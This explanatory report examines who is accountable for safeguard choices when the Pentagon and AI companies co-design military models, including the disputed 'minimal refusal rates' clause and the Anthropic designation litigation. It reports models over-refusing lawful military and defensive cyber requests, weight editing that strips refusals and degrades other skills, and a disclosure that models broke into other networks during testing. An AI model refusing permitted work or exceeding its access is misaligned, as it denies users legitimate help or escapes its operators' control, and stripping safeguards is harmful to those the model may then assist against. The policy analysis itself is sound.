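# Who answers for safety choices when governments and companies design military AI together

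## How military AI is designed jointly, and what it means to be accountable for it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence reports, suggest targets, steer drones, plan supplies and answer soldiers' questions. They rarely build these systems alone. One company, the developer, builds the AI model, and sometimes another, the integrator, fits it into a larger military system. Military users then try the result and ask for changes. This process is co-design when the government and the company both propose, test and revise features without a complete specification at the start.

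Much of the revising concerns safeguards, which are features meant to prevent harm, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs or outputs, human approval steps, and automatic cut-offs. The government and the company loosen some safeguards and tighten others to make the system useful. If the system later contributes to an accident or an unlawful strike, it can be hard to establish which of them decided to leave out a safeguard.

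### A model that refuses too often

Suppose an army unit that trains soldiers to find roadside bombs asks a language model where insurgents usually hide them. The model, which the developer trained for the general public, declines to answer. The request is lawful and routine for this unit, so the unit asks the developer for fewer refusals.

Models do refuse requests of this sort. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 queries written by US Army veterans. The public models' refusal rates, meaning the share of queries each model declined, ranged from about 26 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The veterans looked for queries that a model was likely to refuse, so these figures do not show how often models refuse soldiers in ordinary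 use. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds its own military models.

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study from Scale Labs, found something similar in cybersecurity. In 2,390 examples from a US student cyber-defence competition, models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words, such as "exploit" and "payload", at 2.72 times the rate of equivalent requests in neutral wording. Scale Labs reports that the effect persisted even when users said they were defenders.

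The developer can reduce refusals for the unit in several ways, which differ in their side effects. EdgeRunner tried one on its own product, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that it had tuned for military use. OpenAI has published that model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour. The tuning barely changed the refusal rate on the veterans' queries, which was 97.0 percent for the original and 96.7 percent for the military version. The team then edited the weights to suppress refusing. At a moderate setting, the share of queries answered rose from 3 to 69.5 percent, while scores on other military tasks fell by 2 percent on average. At a strong setting, the model answered 93 percent of the queries, but scores on other tasks fell by 14 percent on average, and by 20 percent on questions about ground maintenance.

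The editing also reduced refusals outside the military domain. On a general set of non-military prompts, a barely edited version refused 95 percent, a moderately edited version 57 percent, and a strongly edited version 10 percent. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a military model should keep every safety behaviour that does not obstruct a mission, and by these figures the edited models did not. They regard the editing as a stopgap and would rather train a military model from the start without the unwanted refusals.

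A low refusal rate is an incomplete requirement. Every query in the veterans' set was legitimate, so a model that answered everything, lawful or not, would score perfectly on it. The same problem arises outside research. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reproduces contract text describing OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" and reports that the text does not describe the requests concerned. OpenAI and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) say that the text was a draft and that the signed contract does not contain the phrase.

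### From specification to iteration

In principle, the older way of buying military equipment gives government and companies separate roles. The government writes a specification, companies bid, the winner builds, and the government tests the product against the specification before accepting it. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, divides the procurement cycle into six phases, from an assessment of operational requirements to a closing review. The process can be slow. The F-35 fighter programme took shape in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011.

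A specification for the refusing model would list which kinds of request it must answer and which it must decline. If the model later answered a request it should have declined, an investigator could check the model against the specification. The investigator would look to the company that built the model and the testers who approved it if the two didn't match, and to the officials who wrote the requirement if they did.

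Goussac and Boulanin explain that AI fits this sequence badly. Developers train, test and retrain a model, so its behaviour keeps changing while officials work through the phases. Acceptance tests were developed for aircraft and missiles that give the same output for the same input, but tests of a machine-learning system can only sample its behaviour. Even before modern AI, the sequential method had proved ineffective for complex software, which led Barry Boehm to propose a "spiral" model of software development in the 1980s.

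In the iterative sequence, the company fields an early version, users report problems, engineers revise it, both sides test it, and the cycle repeats with the next version. The British Ministry of Defence made this its default approach in 2024. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 promotes a "test, fail, adjust" culture, shorter evaluation and certification, and access to the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2026). At that pace, test results may well apply to a version that users have already replaced.

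Much of this work in the United States is done under prototype agreements, a type of contract known as an "other transaction". MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) describes other transactions as flexible agreements exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. Under the governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, prototype projects include "agile development activity" and pilots of commercial technology. If the government selected the participants competitively and then determines that the prototype succeeded, it may award them the production contract without a new competition. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the Pentagon's obligations under prototype agreements at over $16 billion for fiscal year 2024, and found that the department does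 not know to what extent these agreements led to production.

For a project expected to cost more than $100 million, the U.S. Code requires a senior official to determine in writing that this contract form is essential to the project's success or, above $500 million, to critical national security objectives. The same section does not require anyone to record who proposed a change to a safeguard. Agreements worth over $5 million normally must give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the right to examine the parties' records. That requirement does not apply to a company with no other audited government agreement in the preceding year, which could exempt the firms this contract form is meant to attract.

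After a few rounds of joint revision, it becomes unclear who made a safety choice. For example, a military unit complains about a model's refusals, and an engineer at the company suggests editing the weights. A joint team then measures the refusal rate and finds that it has fallen, and an official releases the new version. The complaint has become a requirement that nobody wrote, and each person can truthfully claim to have done only a part. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with four AI companies anticipate such work. The contracts refer to "iterative refinement" of the models, as quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

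Goussac and Boulanin warn that iterative processes "might fragment accountability" if nobody settles how to divide responsibility across compressed timelines. They also think iteration could make responsibility clearer, provided someone answers for each decision point. Their work draws on policy documents, interviews and a workshop rather than a set of failures, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

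### Where a safeguard can sit

What the government or the company can change on its own depends on where the safeguard sits in the system.

| Layer | How it could reduce refusals | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Retrain or edit the model so that it declines less | The developer, or an integrator that holds the weights |
| System instructions (standing text that the model receives ahead of each request) | State that the users are authorised military staff | Whoever configures the deployment: developer, integrator or government administrator |
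| Filters (separate software that screens inputs or outputs) | Stop blocking certain topics | Whoever runs the service: developer, cloud host or integrator |
| Access limits | Give a less restricted version to named users or networks only | Whoever controls the accounts, often the government |
| Human approval | Let an officer release answers that the system would otherwise withhold | The military command, by order or procedure |

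EdgeRunner could edit OpenAI's model because OpenAI had published the weights, but a customer that reaches a model through the developer's servers cannot. In the veterans' test, some models returned blank responses, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 12.8 percent of cases. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute these to filters running outside the model, which they consider much easier to change or remove than trained behaviour. They inferred the filters from the blank responses, so even a careful outside tester may be unable to tell which layer produced a refusal, or whose layer it was. System instructions are easier still to change because they are only a few lines of text. But the student defenders who stated their role still met refusals, so a system instruction stating the user's role might not achieve much either.

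The layers also depend on one another. A developer might agree to remove a model's refusals because only forty vetted analysts can use it. A year later, the command that controls the accounts might open it to a whole division. Each decision may have been sensible when it was made, but nobody decided to give a whole division a model without refusals. Neither side sees the whole system, either. The company may never learn that a headquarters has dropped the approval step under time pressure. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems, and reports that the department has sharply cut back its own testing of major weapons.

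### Four questions in one

Suppose the strongly edited model is used in a motor pool, where a mechanic follows its wrong answer about a brake repair, and the truck crashes and injures a soldier. Before the release, the joint team had measured only refusals. Asking who is responsible now involves four questions.

One question is who caused the crash. Assuming the unedited model would have got the repair right, the unit's request, the engineer's edit, the official's release and the mechanic's trust in the answer all contributed. But contributing does not by itself put someone at fault, and the unit's request was reasonable.

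Who had the duty to prevent it depends on each party's role. Somebody should have retested the model's other skills after the edit, and whether that was the developer's job or a government test office's depends on what the two agreed. If they had no agreement, responsibility may lie with the people who set up the project without assigning the task, even though none of them worked on the model.

The duty to explain can fall on yet another person. The official who released the version will have to explain it to superiors and perhaps to legislators, even if nobody mentioned maintenance questions. The engineer understands the failure far better, but may owe an explanation only to their employer, which may treat the details as a trade secret.

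Courts, contract terms and military discipline determine who pays or can be punished, each under its own rules. The company may pay nothing even though its engineer proposed the edit, because a US legal rule, the government contractor defense, can shield a company from liability for a design that the government approved. The mechanic could face discipline even for a small part in what happened.

A British training scenario shows how easily the questions merge. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, written in collaboration with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, imagines a commander who approves a strike on an AI system's recommendation. The data on civilian movements are flawed, and many civilians die. In the scenario, accountability is shared. Developers answer for the accuracy and ethical integrity of the system, the military organisation answers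 for training and guidelines, and commanders remain "ultimately accountable" for their actions. This list of duties is sound, but the scenario is much vaguer about consequences, describing developers as "perhaps legally liable" for preventable mistakes. It also assumes that developers design the system and soldiers use it. Under co-design, soldiers have helped with the design, so a commander may be relying on a safeguard that colleagues asked the company to weaken.

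### The risk that remains

Every refusal setting for a model carries some risk. A soldier may not get an important answer if the model refuses too much, while a model that refuses too little may help someone it should have turned away. Heavy editing to reduce refusals may also cause the model to make more mistakes on unrelated questions. The risk that remains once all the chosen safeguards are in place is called residual risk. Someone has to decide whether it is tolerable, and a named official's formal decision to allow it is called risk acceptance. US military practice uses tables to match the official's rank to how serious the risk is.

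An official's acceptance of a risk settles fairly well who must explain the harm. It doesn't change who caused the harm, and by itself it need not decide who pays. The developer must still tell the official what it knows, because an official can accept only a risk that someone has described, for a particular version and use. In the motor-pool example, the official might have accepted in writing that the model would sometimes answer requests it should decline, but nobody had accepted the loss of skill in maintenance because nobody had measured it.

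## The Pentagon's prototype agreements with four AI companies

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with four developers of large language models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million, as Bowden reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (2025). The customer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the US armed forces.

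OpenAI's agreement came first, in June, a month before the Pentagon announced all four. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal award record, reproduces the Pentagon's notice that OpenAI would develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office and support work. In its own announcement, OpenAI gave only enterprise examples, such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. It also said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies.

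The $200 million ceiling is a poor guide to how much work took place. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start, and the record, last modified on 31 March 2026, still shows a total of about $2 million. By then the two sides had agreed to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Either the joint work cost the government very little, or its funding appears in another record.

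These agreements are hard to track from outside the government. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website, omits "other transactions" like these because they fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that The Intercept brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal group that has since posted the documents online. The government released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering the original agreements and later amendments. Only OpenAI's documents include the deal for classified networks, and The Intercept is still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI separately over copyright.

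### What the Pentagon said about vetting

Soon after the July announcement, a reporter asked the CDAO whether it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards. In a reply quoted in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defence official wrote that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models during prototyping, and that it was already "exercising risk management practices". The official did not describe any testing done before the awards and declined to answer further questions.

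Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, thought this was a missed opportunity. He thought the official should have said that the department would work with the companies to understand how they test their models. He was happy for staff to experiment, but thought operational use required both the companies' test results and the government's own tests. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, since a government can do far more with the weights than with access to the model alone. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It mentioned "rigorous safety testing" and an international certification, but gave no details of tests done with or for the Pentagon. The other three companies did not respond.

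Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had taken over these awards, and that the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She accepted that some research contracts don't need such testing, but thought that work on "critical national security challenges" does. She added that experiments carry their own risks. For example, if a company tunes a model on sensitive military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers.

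Khlaaf was inferring from the timing and from published test results, so her argument does not prove that the Pentagon skipped vetting. A prototype agreement is also a sensible place to test something. But a prototype can become a working tool, and according to The Intercept, the prototypes from these agreements became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. In that case, the official's 2025 answer is adequate only if the promised assessments took place before the prototypes became working tools.

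Even a thorough test before the awards might have gone out of date quickly. Around the time of the July announcement, xAI's model Grok praised Hitler and produced other antisemitic text. Khlaaf traced this to a change xAI's staff had made to the system instructions. Testing the same trained model a week earlier would not have revealed the behaviour.

### Briefings, benchmarks and advice

All four agreements include an "information sharing" provision, which allows the companies to receive benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on military missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. According to the contract text, the briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies". The Pentagon may therefore influence a company's choices about a model well before the company delivers it.

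A benchmark dataset is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers, and whoever writes one has a lot of influence over the model. Suppose a military office gives a company 500 questions that its analysts need answered, and the company's engineers tune the model until it scores well. If the set contains no request that the model ought to decline, the tuning may well reduce refusals in general, as happened when EdgeRunner edited its own military model. This could happen even though nobody in the military office asked for it and the engineers were only trying to raise the score. An investigator would need to see the dataset to trace the cause.

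In return, the companies agreed to provide access to their best models and to brief the department on how the models perform and where the technology is heading. They will also give feedback on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Google's agreement includes briefings, some classified, on how US adversaries use AI, and seminars on "responsible AI". OpenAI presented its contract partly as a sale of expertise from the start. Its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the CDAO was creating a framework for using that expertise.

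Engineers and policy staff from all four companies also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would act in an imagined crisis. These exercises can reveal problems that benchmarks miss. For example, an officer might forward a model's summary to a targeting cell without saying that a model wrote it. Both the officer and the engineer would then know about the hazard, but unless someone wrote it down, it would be hard to show later that either had known.

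All of this contributes to the "iterative refinement" that the contracts call for in areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the documents appear to be the first explicit account of how closely the leading AI companies work with the Pentagon. She described engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract language that The Intercept quotes is milder than her description, though it includes "warfighting" and autonomous systems. Actual use has gone further than that language. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

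### Companies forecasting the risks of their own models

The agreements also require the companies to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what could go wrong with AI models, including their own. According to the contracts, the companies can help the department understand the risks of models that will soon appear, "to avoid strategic surprise", because they have experience in this kind of forecasting and "a clear vision of the next wave of frontier AI technological developments".

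Khlaaf objects to this arrangement partly because it creates a conflict of interest, since a company that reports serious risks in its own product may lose sales. She also finds that the forecasts AI companies have published so far contain little evidence and are biased towards risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. She doubts the companies' competence, and points to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. She also thinks it is undemocratic for companies to decide which risks are acceptable when lives are at stake. She would rather rely on independent assessment. The AI Now Institute has repeated her criticism on its website.

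The contracts' reason for relying on the companies is a good one, but it covers only future models. An outside assessor cannot test a model that a company has not finished, and often does not know that it exists, so the Pentagon has to ask the people building next year's models about them. Once a model is finished, an independent team can test it, and the company's knowledge of what is coming is no longer a reason to rely on its word.

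Under the quoted clause, companies only have to help the department understand risks, so the government still formally decides which risks to accept. Khlaaf's worry about companies making that decision applies more to practice, where an official without independent test results may have little choice but to adopt the company's view. In 2025 she noted that the Pentagon had just halved the office that oversees its operational testing, a cut that makes this more likely.

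A written forecast could still help divide responsibility after an accident. If a company had warned that its model invents sources when it summarises long reports, officials who used it for that purpose could not claim ignorance. If the company had known about the problem and left it out of the forecast, the official who approved the model would have a fair complaint. For this to work, both sides would have to keep the forecast and a record of who received it. The Intercept quotes the clause requiring forecasts but does not quote any forecast delivered by a company.

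Other industry advice to the Pentagon has drawn similar objections. Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Targets Secretive Musk-Led Pentagon Panel Over 'Enormous Potential Conflicts of Interest'* describes a suit by three watchdog groups against Project Meridian, a panel on future warfare led by Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies sell to the military. The groups are suing under a law that requires federal advisory committees with outside members to have a balanced membership and to open their records and meetings. Under the four agreements, the companies advise the Pentagon as part of a contract, and the public learned of this advice only because a news organisation sued.

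### Engineers in the field and oversight under redaction

Later, amended versions of the agreements contain extra deliverables (things the companies must provide). The government redacted the descriptions of these deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out during the talks over the amendments.

OpenAI signed an amendment on 27 February 2026 that extended its services to classified networks. Under the amendment, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use the system. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare.

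These engineers could make it either easier or harder to tell who made a decision. An engineer at a headquarters sees how officers actually use the model and can report a problem the same day. But if an officer complains that the model will not summarise an intercepted message, the engineer might also change the system instructions on the spot, with no contract amendment and possibly no record. It is unclear from the passages The Intercept quotes whether the engineers may do this, or whose approval they would need.

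Anthropic seems to have used its engineers partly as a safeguard. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's staff helped deploy Claude Gov, its model for classified work, and could monitor users' queries. The blogger had not seen the contract and did not know whether it guaranteed this access or the Pentagon merely allowed it. If it was not guaranteed, the Pentagon could withdraw it without amending the contract.

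OpenAI's February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight" that might answer some of these questions, but the government redacted all of it. The section could give OpenAI a right to monitor use, give the Pentagon a right to inspect the model, or deal with something else. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but those companies may have oversight terms in their agreements for classified networks, which are not yet public.

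A company may know very little about how the military uses its model. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know.

The number of agreements has risen. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put their technology on classified systems, according to US senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The eight include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which xAI is now part of. Warren complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse.

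### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents is a text of P00003, a modification to OpenAI's agreement. It requires OpenAI to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", and defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this wording is in their contract. The table shows the sequence of events as reported by The Intercept.

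| Date | What happened | Who proposed, rejected or agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 6 February 2026 | Someone drafts a text of P00003 with the phrase "minimal refusal rates" | The Pentagon proposed it, according to OpenAI | The released text, which has no draft marking |
| Date not given | The phrase comes out of the agreement | OpenAI rejected it and the Pentagon agreed to remove it, according to OpenAI | A statement by OpenAI's spokesperson |
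| 6 February 2026 | Both sides sign for an expanded version of P00003 | Both agreed to a version; whether it was the released text is in dispute | A separate signed document |
| 27 February 2026 | Both sides sign the amendment for classified networks | Both agreed | The released amendment, which keeps the heading about Mission Models but has all the text under it redacted |
| Before 8 September 2026 | A Justice Department lawyer confirms that the released P00003 is the signed version | Both had agreed to the phrase, if the lawyer was right | The lawyer's answer to The Intercept |
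| Hours later | The lawyer says to disregard the confirmation | The Pentagon takes no position and asks for more time | The lawyer's second answer |
| Days later | The lawyer states that the text was not the final version and promises the correct one, with no date | No agreement to the released text, if the lawyer was right this time | The lawyer's third answer |
| After that | A Pentagon spokesperson denies that the phrase is in any active contract with OpenAI | No current agreement to the phrase, according to the Pentagon | The spokesperson's statement |

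The lawyer withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then told The Intercept that the document might be a draft, although he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. A companion Intercept article mentions two documents containing requests for fewer refusals, and the denials cover both.

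There is reasonable evidence both that the signed contract contains the phrase and that it doesn't. The Intercept had asked for final, signed documents and explicitly excluded drafts. The Pentagon's staff released this text in response, and the government's lawyer at first confirmed it. If the signed contract lacks the phrase, the staff must have picked the wrong file and the lawyer must have missed the error, which is believable if two versions carried the same number. Both parties to the contract now deny that the phrase is in force, and OpenAI would be foolish to lie about this, since the correct document could expose the lie.

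OpenAI's denial covers more than the Pentagon's. OpenAI says that it "never agreed" to language requiring minimal refusal rates, while the Pentagon's spokesperson says only that the phrase is absent from "any active" contract. The Pentagon's statement would be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks in February before the next amendment replaced it. There is no evidence that this happened, and the spokesperson may have attached no importance to the word "active". So far, the only support for OpenAI's broader claim is its own statement.

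There is less dispute that the Pentagon, at least at some point, wanted models that refuse less. OpenAI itself describes the text as a draft the department had proposed. If OpenAI's whole account is right, this was a fairly orderly safety decision in which the government asked for a change, the company objected and the government gave way. But the evidence for the objection is a spokesperson's statement made months later. Emails or marked-up drafts from the negotiation would show much more clearly who objected and why.

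The dispute still appears unresolved. Udinmwen's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (2026) retold the story on 13 September but included no corrected contract. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 26 November, covers the limits OpenAI says it has placed on military use but does not mention refusal rates.

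### What a corrected contract would leave open

If the Pentagon released the correct version of P00003 and the phrase was not in it, we would know that OpenAI had no contractual duty to minimise refusals under that modification, but not whether the models it delivered refuse less than the public ones.

OpenAI could have reduced refusals without the phrase. The amendment of 27 February keeps the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", so some work of that kind probably remained part of the deal. Refining a model for intelligence analysts would naturally include getting it to answer questions about weapons and attacks. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and engineers might routinely relax such refusals to make the military version useful. OpenAI may instead have left its refusals unchanged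 and only improved the model's understanding of military documents, which would also fit the contract.

Anthropic's experience suggests that this sort of adjustment is ordinary. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, reports that, according to the record of a later court case, Claude refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic then developed Claude Gov to handle more national security work. According to thezvi, Claude Gov kept some refusals and also had separate filters, called classifiers, that could block a request or flag it for later review. So a company can adapt a model's refusals for the military while keeping other safeguards, and it may do so even if the contract doesn't demand minimal refusals.

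It is also unclear who would have made the change, because different parties may control the training, the system instructions and the filters. An engineer placed at a headquarters could be involved in any of the three.

The paperwork also includes no test results. The disputed phrase sets no number, so "minimal" is open to interpretation. Khlaaf thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". A more limited reading is that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals of lawful, routine requests, such as those US Army veterans wrote for FitzGerald and colleagues. To choose between these readings, an investigator would need refusal rates from before and after the change on two sets of requests, one that the model should answer and one that it should decline. Khlaaf would be largely right if both rates had fallen sharply, but her reading would look too pessimistic if refusals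 had fallen only on the requests the model should answer.

New guidance may soon give the Pentagon a better basis for asking such questions. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that purchasing officials may ask companies about their models' training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. The guidance is meant to enforce an executive order against political bias in AI, and officials can adapt its template clauses to each purchase. They could perhaps use it to ask how often a military model refuses requests and who changed that rate. MeriTalk does not report any requirement to ask these questions or publish the answers.

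## The 2026 dispute over who has the final say on safeguards

In early 2026, while negotiating with OpenAI, the Pentagon was also arguing with Anthropic about whether a developer may put any limits on lawful military use of its model. By March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and Anthropic had sued. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts.

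US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial policy, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself could identify a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the strike. These prohibitions caused no trouble for a long time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

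### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In the AI strategy he issued that day, he instructed officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

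The term, as Lin quotes it, covers what the military may do with a model, not how the model behaves, so a contract could permit a task that the model refuses. Much of the later argument was about whether Anthropic's two prohibitions were only promises in a contract or were also part of Claude's training.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without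 the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determinations on 3 March. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

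### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The California case concerned the other law, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Both laws allow the government to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its function.

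Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, that Hegseth had failed to follow required procedures, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had largely abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic had back-door access to Claude on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government still claimed that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, but Lin thought this claim rested mainly on the company's criticism of the administration.

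The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that a developer who trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it functions, and that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He also found that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks.

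Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to protect government systems against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

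The two laws define their terms differently, which lawyers have cited to explain how both rulings can stand, but the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), thought they acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. He relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and moved against the company only after the talks failed.

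Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion, but it explains less well why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic. The California case included that wider ban, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the exclusion under the 2018 law, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The courts also differed over an incident during an overseas military operation, which media reports in the case file identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive speaking to a software vendor had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. The D.C. Circuit treated this as a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin found nothing to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something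 else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. A short note written at the time of the conversation might have resolved much of this.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely, noting that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s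 Case Next?*, 2026).

In California, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September ruling, reports no further action in that case. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or a later appeal changes this, Anthropic enters December 2026 with one designation blocked and the other in force. The one in force alone lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

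The courts were deciding how heavily the government could penalise a company for saying no to it, and neither ruled on who ought to control a model's safeguards. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor, and the D.C. Circuit did not order Anthropic to change Claude. Either side could have stopped working with the other, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

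### Why the Pentagon wants the final say

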